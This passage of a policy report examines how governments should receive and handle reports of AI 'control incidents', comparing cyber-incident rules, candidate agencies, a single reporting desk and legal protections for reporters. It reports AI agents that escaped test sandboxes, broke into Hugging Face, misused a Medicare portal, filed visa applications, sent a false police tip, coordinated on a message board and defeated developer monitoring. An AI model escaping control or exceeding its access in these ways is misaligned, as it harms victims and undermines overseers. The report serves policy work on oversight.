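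NIST's workshop in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, covered both attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST now plans to update its general incident response guide and clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do.

### What the form asks

CISA published a new version of its online incident form on 9 November. Mascellino says the form has questions about four kinds of cause: malicious software, hacking, insiders, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). For the details, the form uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, such as getting into a network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and copying out data. This shared vocabulary lets an analyst compare reports from a bank and a water company without guessing whether both use a term in the same way.

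Much of the Hugging Face attack would fit this form. ATT&CK has entries for using stolen credentials, running code on someone else's servers and copying out private files, and they apply whether a person or an agent does these things.

OpenAI would have had more difficulty with the same form. Of its four categories, the best match for an agent that misuses access its own company gave it is probably "insider threat", which calls to mind an angry employee. ATT&CK describes what an intruder did and some of the aims behind it, such as staying hidden or stealing data. It has no entry for an agent that already had the answer to its test and broke into a company to satisfy a check that didn't exist. An engineer who wants to prevent the next escape would need to know several other things:

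- which model the agent used, and whether the developer had released it
- what the agent's instructions were, and which limits it broke
- which safeguards the developer had switched off for the test
- whether other copies of the agent were still running

NIS2 has the same fault to a lesser degree. It requires an organisation to state in its 24-hour early warning whether it suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". A victim of an escaped agent could reasonably answer yes, no or don't know.

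This mismatch is the easiest to fix because it only requires changing the questions on a form. CISA has just shown that it can change them without waiting for CIRCIA.

### Escapes without a break-in

No cyber rule would apply to the remaining cases. Of the eight cases that companies or journalists had made public, Anthropic's visa applications and its false police tip involved no break-in. The German wiki case probably didn't either, if the agents edited its pages as any visitor could.

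The visa applications are the most telling case, because the State Department is a federal civilian agency and so already has to report incidents to CISA. It had nothing to report, because nobody had compromised its systems and 20 incomplete applications look like 20 people who gave up halfway through a long form. The definition of an incident for federal agencies is wider than CIRCIA's and also covers violations of law or of acceptable-use policies. The applications might qualify on a broad reading, but the department could have reported them on that basis only if someone had noticed that the applicant was an AI agent.

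The Philadelphia police would probably have to report under CIRCIA too, since the proposed rule covers emergency services in places with at least 50,000 people. They would have to tell CISA if ransomware locked their computers, but probably not if a false tip sent officers to the wrong house, because the computers would still be working.

Such cases seem serious enough that the government should hear about them, or are at least likely to become so. Agents are getting more access to payments, bookings and official forms, and they can use all of these without hacking anything. An agent that files 20,000 visa applications instead of 20 would do real damage to a visa office, but a security team would see only unusually heavy use.

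### What the cyber rules would bring

Despite these gaps, there is a serious case for building on the cyber rules. CISA already has a reporting portal, staff who read the reports, and practice in warning other organisations. The government also has a general plan for large cyber incidents. A draft update from CISA (2024) divides the work into helping the victim protect its systems, pursuing whoever is responsible, supplying intelligence, and managing the victim's own response. Most of that would be useful when an agent breaks into a system, although pursuing the agent makes little sense when its developer can switch it off.

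The volume would also be manageable. CISA expects more than 200,000 reports under CIRCIA by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024), which would have averaged about 25,000 a year if reporting had started in 2026. Nobody knows how many escapes there are, but many of the AI companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands over the summer, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Even 2,000 reports a year would add only 8% to CISA's expected load.

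CISA estimates that the rule will cost over $2.6 billion, including the government's share, or about $13,000 per report. At that rate, 2,000 reports a year from AI developers would cost $26 million annually. Cost is not a strong objection when it is spread over a few of the richest companies in the world.

The number of reports is a poor guide to how hard they are to handle, though. An analyst who has handled 500 ransomware cases knows what to look for in the next one, but may not know what to do with 80,000 lines of an agent's working notes, or how to tell whether the developer has repaired the model or only blocked one website.

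Duplication is a better argument for using existing rules, since companies already complain that they may have to report one incident several times. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a panel held by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, heard that a utility may have to report to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. About 72,000 of the organisations that CIRCIA would cover, or 23%, are defence contractors and subcontractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon. A forthcoming rule will give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches of sensitive government information, and Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, describes it as nearly complete.

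AI developers that sell to the government could fall under several of these rules at once. If a developer's agent escaped from a test, read sensitive government files on the company's own servers and then broke into a water utility, the developer might have to file one report under the contractor rule, another with CISA for the intrusion on its own systems and a third with the EU's AI Office. The utility would have to file its own report with CISA and perhaps another with its state regulator. There would be four or five reports of one event, most due within the first 72 hours, and the one to the AI Office may well be the only one that describes the agent's role.

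CIRCIA is meant to reduce such duplication. It set up a council to bring federal reporting rules into line, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Any AI rule added afterward should take that work into account.

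### Extending the cyber rules to developers

One design would widen CIRCIA's reporting duty so that a company whose agent causes a substantial cyber incident on somebody else's systems would have to report it, just as the victim does.

This would fix the most damaging mismatch, because the duty to report would fall on the party with the logs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Those duties were due to start in September 2026. They show that cyber law can place a reporting duty on the company that made a product as well as on the victim, though they don't fit escaped agents.

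In the United States, CISA could not make this change alone. The statute puts the duty to report on the entity that experiences the incident, so Congress would have to amend it. Congress would also have to change the deadline to get faster warnings, because the statute forbids CISA to require a report sooner than 72 hours after the company comes to believe an incident has occurred, even if the agent is still loose.

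If developers had to report every incident that their models caused, they would have to report every break-in in which a criminal used their chatbot, and reports about escapes would get lost among thousands about misuse. Limiting the duty to agents run by the developer, or by an outside laboratory on its behalf, would avoid most of this. It would also exclude cases such as a shipping company losing control of its AI purchasing agent, but that gap is acceptable for a first law.

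An amendment of this kind cannot cover the visa applications or the police tip. Congress could stretch the definition of a cyber incident to include them, but then the definition would no longer mean much to the other 316,000 organisations that have to apply it.

### Adding an AI section to the form

CISA could instead keep the reporting duties as they are and add questions to its form. It could ask whether the organisation thinks an AI agent was responsible and why, whether the organisation knows who was running the agent, and whether the activity has stopped. If the reporter is the agent's operator, they would also get a second page of questions about the model, the task and the safeguards.

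This is by far the cheapest of the designs, and CISA could probably do it in months. It would mainly help victims, who now have no obvious place to report that they suspect the intruder was an AI agent. If Hugging Face had ticked a box to report this suspicion in July, CISA would have had a reason to call the few companies able to run hundreds of such agents at once.

The answers would often be wrong. Victims can't easily tell whether an attacker is an escaped agent, a criminal's agent, or a fast human with good tools, and after a year of headlines many will suspect AI in any attack they don't understand. CISA should follow up by phone when a victim ticks the box, but should keep the answers out of any official count of control incidents.

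The larger weakness of improving the form is that developers would still have no duty to report an attack on others. An engineer who found 20 visa applications in the logs would also still be unsure whether a form for cyber incidents applied.

### A separate channel that forwards cyber cases

The third option is a channel built for control incidents. Developers and evaluators would use it to report any significant control incident, whether or not it involved hacking, on a form that begins with questions about the agent. The channel's staff would send CISA a copy of each report in which an agent had entered, altered or disrupted someone else's system.

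Only this design would fix all four mismatches, provided the law made reporting compulsory. The company with the logs would file the report, the questions would cover the source as well as the target, and the company could report a false police tip as easily as a stolen password. A bill introduced in Congress in June, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. The bill deals more with capabilities than with incidents, but one channel could take reports of both.

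This approach has drawbacks. The government would have to hire people who can read an agent's logs, and AI companies want the same people and pay them far more. It would also add a 14th federal form. Sorting cases would take time, and staff would sometimes get it wrong. If they decided on Friday that a case was not a cyber case and changed their minds on Monday, the victim would have lost a weekend of response time.

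Existing law offers a way to limit the duplication. Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies that receive incident reports must make written agreements to share them with CISA quickly enough to meet CIRCIA's deadlines. CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has already given substantially the same information to another agency under such an agreement. A developer whose agents had accessed its secrets could therefore meet both duties by filing once, through the AI channel. If the first alert arrived within 24 hours, the staff would have two days left before CIRCIA's deadline.

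Forwarding would have to work in the other direction too. Victims often learn of an escape before the developer does, so CISA would need to pass on any victim's report that mentioned a suspected agent. The AI section on CISA's form would be most useful here, because without it CISA staff would have no simple way to identify those reports.

Of these designs, the separate channel looks like the best long-term answer, and the extra questions on CISA's form would be a start that need not wait for Congress. Widening CIRCIA comes third. Like a compulsory channel, it would require a new law, but it would miss at least two of the eight known cases. The argument for widening it becomes stronger if Congress is willing to amend an old law but not to pay for a new office. Even a duty that covered only break-ins would have required OpenAI to tell the US government about the Medicare portal within 72 hours,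 starting on 11 August at the latest. Services Australia would not have learned of the incident through that report unless US officials had passed it on.

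## Which agency should receive the report

A separate channel for control incidents needs an office to run it, and no federal law designates one. A developer that discovers an escape today could report it to at least four federal bodies: the Super Intelligence Force, NIST, NSA and CISA. It might also report the escape to the FBI if it suspects a crime.

### Six tests for a receiving agency

The 2026 cases suggest what the job requires.

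- **Staff at all hours.** OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal arrived at 2.42am, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. An agent that is still loose can do a lot in that time.
- **Ability to understand a model's behaviour.** Somebody has to read the agent's record of actions and know what to ask next, such as whether other copies are running.
- **Legal power to act.** The office may need to demand logs, or to make a developer stop a test.
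- **Secure handling.** An early report may describe an open hole in a victim's server and the trick that got agents past a developer's controls. Foreign spies would like to read both.
- **Distance from enforcement and from promotion of the industry.** Companies are less candid with an office that can fine them, and an office whose job is to help the industry grow has a reason to play down bad news.
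- **Reach to victims.** The office has to be able to warn a hospital or a small wiki, and they have to know that it exists.

An office can have the legal power to demand logs and still be separate from enforcement, with no power to fine anyone for what the logs contain. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes, can subpoena evidence but cannot penalise an airline.

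### The federal candidates

CISA does best on hours and reach. It has a round-the-clock operations centre, takes reports from anyone, and warns organisations when it learns that a ransomware gang has got into their networks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* that the agency changed its incident form in November, partly to help analysts decide which reports to read first. CISA mostly helps victims rather than punishing them, and its job does not include promoting AI companies.

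CISA's weakness is its staffing. It began 2025 with about 3,400 staff and lost roughly a third of them by the end of the year. Those who remain know a lot about intruders but probably much less about why a model ignores its instructions. CISA also can't order a developer to switch an agent off. Once CIRCIA takes effect, CISA will be able to subpoena a company that hides a covered cyber incident, but that power won't help with a false police tip.

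CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests advanced models, is probably the civilian federal body best able to work out what went wrong inside an agent, but it wasn't set up to handle emergencies. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), gave NIST and the centre the task of working with industry to include AI in standards and response frameworks. That task involves writing emergency procedures rather than receiving reports as incidents happen.

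AI companies have little reason to fear NIST, because it does not regulate them. But NIST is not as clearly separate from efforts to promote the industry, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. In June 2025, the department said the role of NIST's AI centre would include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center has far less reach than CISA. It is in the part of the NSA that works with defence contractors. The NSA is very good at keeping secrets and knows as much about hacking as anyone, but a police department or a volunteer wiki moderator would not think to call it. It also has little power over private developers.

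The NSA may also define the problem too narrowly. The guidance it wrote with NIST and CISA counts incidents even if they affect no one outside the developer. But in its own press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as "significant actions with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, and its three examples are unauthorised network activity, data theft and break-ins. This could just be loose drafting, but staff who screened reports by that description might set aside a report of an agent that had defeated its developer's monitoring and affected nothing outside the developer.

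The FBI has offices across the country, staff on duty at night, and the ability to get search warrants. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement in July, as most victims would. But the FBI gathers evidence for prosecutors at the Justice Department, so a company's lawyers would want to check every word of a report before sending it. The main federal hacking law also fits escapes badly, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, there may be no clear responsible party. The FBI could spend months on a case in which prosecutors can't charge anyone. It should still get a copy of a report when the culprit is unknown, because at that stage an escaped agent looks much like a criminal's agent.

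### The states, the EU and the UK

SB 53 sends reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The office has a 24-hour warning centre and hosts the state's cybersecurity centre, but it has no obvious expertise in AI models. The attorney general enforces the law, so California has already separated receiving reports from punishing companies. SB 53 also lets the office accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict. A federal channel that met this condition could spare developers from filing twice.

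New York chose a financial regulator to receive these reports. The amended RAISE Act creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which has taken cyber incident reports from banks and insurers for years, also on a 72-hour deadline. The department understands deadlines and evidence, but companies also know it for large fines. Illinois's law will add another state reporting route in January.

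The EU AI Office has the most legal power of any candidate. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and its parent body, the European Commission, can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though some work on encouraging AI research and adoption. Companies may hesitate to confide in it, since it investigated OpenAI after receiving the company's report.

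The UK's AI Security Institute resembles CAISI. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and tests models with developers' consent, but it can't compel a company to do anything. It belongs to the government department that promotes British technology. The victim of a computer break-in in Britain would normally call the National Cyber Security Centre.

The ratings below are rough and reflect each body's present role.

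| Body | Hours | Model expertise | Power over developers | Secure handling | Distance from enforcement | Distance from promotion | Reach to victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISA | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| CAISSI | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| NSA's centre | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| FBI and Justice Department | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
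| California's emergency office | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| New York's financial regulator | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| EU AI Office | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| UK AI Security Institute | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |

Only the NSA rates well on both hours and expertise, but it is among the hardest for an ordinary victim to reach. CISA and CAISI have almost opposite strengths, so combining them makes more sense than choosing between them.

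### What Washington is building

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are vice chair Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from CISA, which has the reporting desk, or the Commerce Department, which has the civilian testers. Stan reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the White House accord.

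The task force's 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third is the closest to control incidents.

Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), has to design the process by which companies will warn the government. The process should cover hacks and jailbreaks as well as control incidents. None of the dates the White House published in early December apply to it.

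Companies had begun reporting to the task force before it had a charter. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, writes that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October about the visa applications. The company also told the task force that the activity had stopped. Notifying two offices about one harmless incident is not a heavy burden, but nobody had settled which office should follow up.

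The task force would be a poor permanent recipient. Its leaders all have other jobs, and one of them heads an enforcement agency. Michael has also vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. That threat may well lead companies to report more often, but it is less likely to make their reports candid. The task force later called for leniency towards companies that report, which suggests that some of its members see this problem.

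The day after Michael got his assignment, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which added a second route for reports. Its Key Practice 9 is "Notify Government". Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for telling the three agencies about both incidents and near-misses.

Sending the report to three agencies has some merit because each would look for different things. CISA could look for victims, NIST for weaknesses in the developer's tests, and the NSA for techniques that a foreign military might copy. But each agency might assume that another has called the developer back. NIST's November workshop report still lists incident information sharing as future work.

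Congress may add a third route for reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills: the MONITOR Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's emergency office would probably keep receiving reports whichever bill passed.

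### The case for a military or intelligence recipient

The best argument for sending reports to a security agency is that the worst escapes would be national emergencies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), deals with situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. If an agent copied itself onto servers in several countries and began attacking power companies, few people would want the report to go first to a standards agency.

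*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system for such cases. Ortega works at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. For instance, a developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur break into a power station. If a user then got the model to do most of the work of breaking in, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the power station was unharmed. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require every relevant developer to improve its security.

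This definition is clever because it makes the developer say in advance what would count as bad news. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, and most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and any version adopted now would need to include them.

The proposal is also weaker support for a military recipient than it might seem. Ortega models it on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which are run by civilian bodies including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Institutes of Health. A report about a national security threat does not have to go to a military or intelligence agency.

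Secrecy is another argument for choosing an intelligence agency. A collection of reports on how agents escaped every major developer's sandbox would be very valuable to a hostile government. But an agency that classifies part of a report and then has to ask permission to share it may warn the victim late. Foreign companies may also be reluctant to send details of their networks to the NSA.

Britain and Australia partly answer this objection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ's Australian counterpart. Both take reports from ordinary businesses and publish plain advice, so an intelligence agency can run a public reporting desk. But both centres needed years to build one, and each has a public identity distinct from its parent agency. The United States already has CISA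 for that purpose, and copying the British arrangement would mean duplicating CISA inside the NSA.

The Department of War has a different problem, because it buys and uses the developers' products. In early 2026 it fought publicly with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. A company in such a dispute would hesitate to send the other side a frank account of its failures.

### The case for a regulator

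In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. Reports that companies are legally required to make usually go to a regulator, while those collected for learning often go to an agency that cannot punish anyone.

A regulator has the advantage of being able to act on the report. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. One possible reason is that companies took more care once they knew they would have to report failures to somebody who could act on them. Letting the public report to regulators has also improved product safety.

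The familiar drawback of sending reports to a regulator is that companies disclose less. Another is that the regulator may not want the reports. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that could reflect badly on them. This could become a serious problem under the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get the new regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Suppose the regulator approves a model in March and in May starts receiving reports that the model's agents ignore their limits. Each report is also evidence that the approval was a mistake, and the officials who granted it would decide how seriously to take the report.

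Aviation avoids this by dividing the work among three agencies. The FAA regulates airlines, the NTSB investigates accidents, and NASA receives voluntary reports. Pilots trust NASA with these reports more than they would trust the FAA, because NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

A neutral recipient is not enough on its own. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also had NASA run its version, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads (3%) joined. Some later left because they thought it wasn't working. AI developers look more like the railroads than like aviation. They compete fiercely and have no equivalent of the pilots' unions that helped build some of the FAA's other programmes.

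The rail example supports a legal duty to report more than it supports making a regulator the recipient. A federal law could impose the duty without sending reports to the regulator, as California does. If Congress creates a new Commerce regulator, it could take the role that the attorney general has in California.

### The case for a civilian agency that is not a regulator

Nearly all the people and organizations affected by the 2026 incidents were civilian: a software company, a health agency, a police department, the State Department's visa staff and the volunteers who ran a wiki. They needed a plain warning and someone to call. A civilian agency can provide both without clearing the warning through a classification office.

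An agency's reach matters because people rarely report problems to the government. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Organisations that suffer a break-in are more likely than consumers to involve the authorities, but the same tendency probably applies to them. For its first few years, a new AI office would be unknown to the people whose reports it most needs.

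The main objection to a civilian recipient is that it might not be able to do the job. CISA has lost staff, which is a real concern, and a future administration could cut it again. It also lacks expertise in AI models, but that is easier to fix because CAISI could post some of its testers there. Even with those testers, CISA would lack the power to make a developer stop a test. Congress could give that power to the regulator and let the office that receives reports ask the regulator to use it in an emergency.

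CISA should therefore receive the reports, and specialists from CAISI should analyze the logs. The NSA would advise when needed. This would use each body's existing strengths and leave enforcement to other agencies.

### How a single desk would work

A single intake point takes every report and sends copies to the agencies that need them. The Coast Guard already runs one in the United States, the National Response Center, for reports of oil and chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. The centre passes reports of ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration, so a factory manager whose tank is leaking into a river doesn't have to know which agency is responsible.

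A desk for control incidents could sort reports with a few rules:

- CAISSI gets every report, because every one concerns a model's behaviour.
- CISA's cyber analysts get a copy if the agent entered or altered somebody else's system.
- The FBI gets one if nobody knows who was running the agent, or if someone suspects a crime.
- The NSA gets one if the agent reached a defence contractor or a national security system.
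- If the agent used a public service, as in the visa and police cases, the agency that runs the service gets a warning at once.

The table counts the notifications that governments would have received if the attack on Hugging Face had happened in December 2026 instead of July. It covers two cases, one in which both companies follow every current rule and request, and one in which Hugging Face again goes only to law enforcement. It leaves out California, whose officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold, and the warnings that OpenAI would have to give the victims in either case.

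| Notification | Present arrangement | Single desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI to US federal bodies | 4 (the task force, NIST, NSA and CISA) | 1 |
| OpenAI to the EU AI Office | 1 | 1 |
| Hugging Face to US authorities | 1 | 1 |
| The desk to other US recipients | 0 | 4 (CAISSI, CISA's cyber analysts, the FBI and the task force) |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** |

The single desk would raise the total number of notifications from six to seven. But the two companies would send only three of them, and the other four would come from people whose job is to know the right recipients. If OpenAI could satisfy Key Practice 9 with one message copied to three agencies, the companies' present total would fall from six to four, and with the single desk they would send only one fewer.

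The better reason for a single desk is that it would receive both companies' reports. Under the present arrangement, Hugging Face's report would go to law enforcement and OpenAI's to four other bodies, and someone would have to notice that they described the same event.

If the desk makes a mistake, it can hold up everyone who relies on it. It should therefore send copies widely and early, before anyone has finished analysing the report, and show the sender who has received one. A developer that saw no mention of the FBI could then ask why. The desk would also hold a collection of sandbox failures that spies would want, so the copies it forwards should leave out technical details that the recipient doesn't need; the police in Philadelphia, for example, only had to know that a tip was false.

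Alternatively, many agencies could receive reports on one standard form and combine their records later, which Wei and Heim call a "federated" system. This is more robust, because no single office can lose a report, and it needs less reorganisation. But combining records later suits research better than emergencies. Aviation's records of collisions with birds and other animals suggest that a main desk can coexist with other routes. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and together these systems capture an estimated 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft. A company should be allowed to call the FBI or California's emergency office first, as long as that office passes the report on.

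The desk would not be expensive. At 2,000 reports a year, it would receive five or six a day. Keeping two people on duty at all hours would take 336 hours of work a week, which requires about ten full-time staff after allowing for leave and training. The specialists who read the logs would cost more and be harder to hire, though they would not all have to work nights.

Much of this could start without Congress. NIST, NSA and CISA could agree that a report to any one of them counts as a report to all three, and publish one phone number that CISA's staff already answer at night. Michael could adopt the same number for the task force's process before 12 February instead of building a separate system at the Department of War. He would still get early warnings, and a developer whose agent had escaped would have only one American number to call.

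## Confidentiality, liability and publication

A desk that receives every report of an AI escape will hold documents that many people want to read. Suppose OpenAI had written a fully candid report on the Hugging Face attack in July. The company would have had to admit that a team had known about the agents' message board since late May and that the tests continued anyway. Engineers at other companies could have used this to check whether their own agents had message boards. Hackers would have wanted the explanation of how the agents got from a sandbox to the internet, rivals would have wanted the design of the tests, and California's attorney general, who is now suing OpenAI, would have wanted the dates.

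Investors may soon want these reports too. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, according to Hoefer's article, and shareholders in listed companies often sue when bad news lowers the share price. A company's lawyers therefore have good reasons to make a report shorter and vaguer than the company's engineers would.

Governments try to counter this by protecting reports. "Safe harbour" can refer to several kinds of protection, so a company may get one kind when it needs another.

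### Five kinds of protection

An **exemption from public-records requests** prevents journalists, rivals and hackers from using such requests to get an agency's copy of the report. In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the states have similar laws. Confidential business information is often exempt already, but a special exemption saves the company from arguing each time that its report qualifies. The exemption does not keep the report out of a lawsuit, because a court can order the company to hand over its own copy.

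A **limit on use by regulators** prevents an agency from fining a company based on what the company reported. The agency can usually still act on the same facts if it learns them from another source.

**Exclusion from evidence** keeps the report out of a trial. A strong version also keeps it out of discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents.

**Preserved privilege** is narrower. When a company asks its lawyers for legal advice, the conversation is normally privileged, so opponents can't see it. The company can lose the privilege by showing the material to an outsider, but a rule can provide that showing it to the government does not count. Such a rule protects only material that was already privileged. After Capital One's data breach in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give a security firm's report to the customers who were suing it, because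 the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. A company would struggle to argue that a report required by law is legal advice.

The last protection is removing names from a report before an agency shares it more widely. This works well when thousands of people could have written the report.

All five protect the report. A waiver of penalties is a bigger concession, because it forgives some of the conduct that the report describes.

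### What the existing rules provide

The table compares five sets of rules. The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme (PCII), which CISA runs under a 2002 law, lets companies confidentially share security information about critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical details of cyber threats with each other and the government.

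| Protection | CIRCIA | PCII | 2015 Act | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on use by regulators | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| Kept out of court | Yes | In civil cases | No, but nobody can sue over the sharing itself | No | No |
| Privilege preserved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed |
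| Names removed | When CISA shares a report outside government | In public warnings | Some personal details | In the state's annual summary | Not required |

CIRCIA gives companies the most protection. Neither the report nor any document that a company creates solely to prepare it can be used in court or demanded in discovery. Federal, state and local governments may not use information they got solely from the report to regulate the company, unless they accept reports to CISA as meeting their own reporting rules. Federal agencies can still use the information to investigate crimes arising from the incident. Voluntary reports get the same protections as compulsory ones.

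Congress wrote those terms for victims. It was asking a hospital that criminals had just attacked to tell the government about it, and it seemed unfair to let the hospital's report be used against it. If Congress widened CIRCIA to make developers report their agents' break-ins and changed nothing else, the same terms would protect a developer whose agent attacked the hospital, even though the developer caused the incident.

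PCII has a different problem because it covers only voluntary submissions. A developer could perhaps use it today to describe a vulnerability in its own sandbox, by arguing that its systems belong to the information technology sector. If Congress made such reports compulsory, the programme would no longer cover them. Even now, using it for the visa forms or the police tip would be hard to justify.

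California gives developers much less protection. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, but it does not bar their use in court or by regulators. The emergency office that receives a report may send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Having one office receive reports and another enforce the law therefore protects developers less than it seems to, because the first office can pass a report to the second.

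The EU relies mainly on official secrecy. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that companies give it, and EU rules on access to documents let it refuse many public requests. But the AI Office can use a company's report against it. OpenAI was investigated after it reported the Hugging Face attack. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for the most powerful models, and adding one would have little downside.

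### The 2015 Act and the White House's offer

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is still in force. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and has since extended it for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). At least one news report in December described the Act as having lapsed in January, apparently without accounting for the later extensions. Information that companies share before the Act expires stays protected afterwards.

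Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that without the Act "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". That fairly describes what the Act does for ordinary cyber defence, but it would do less for reports of escapes, because it protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The Act would probably have covered OpenAI if it had sent other companies the internet addresses its agents used, or the flaw they exploited at Hugging Face. An account of what the agents' instructions were and why nobody acted on the warning in May would be much harder to fit into those categories.

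In October the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reported. At a meeting on 12 November it looked for ways to reduce the liability risk of reporting, though accounts differ on who would benefit. The Chinese financial news site that reported the call to cap penalties referred to AI companies in its headline. The administration's statement, as summarised in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), was narrower, mentioning options for letting critical infrastructure providers disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. AI developers came up separately, in connection with the national reporting standards that Emil Michael is preparing.

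A written policy followed on 7 December. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) quotes a White House memo telling agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and to take lawful steps that encourage voluntary sharing. The policy lasts 12 months and covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). Agencies are expected to propose ways to reduce the liability that a report can bring, but companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing* (The News International, 2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the 2015 Act.

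The memo could only be a partial fix, because the White House can tell federal agencies how to use their discretion but cannot stop a private lawsuit or bind a state attorney general. It would not have prevented the California suit against OpenAI. It also could not replace the 2015 Act's exemption from antitrust law, which competitors need to warn one another freely.

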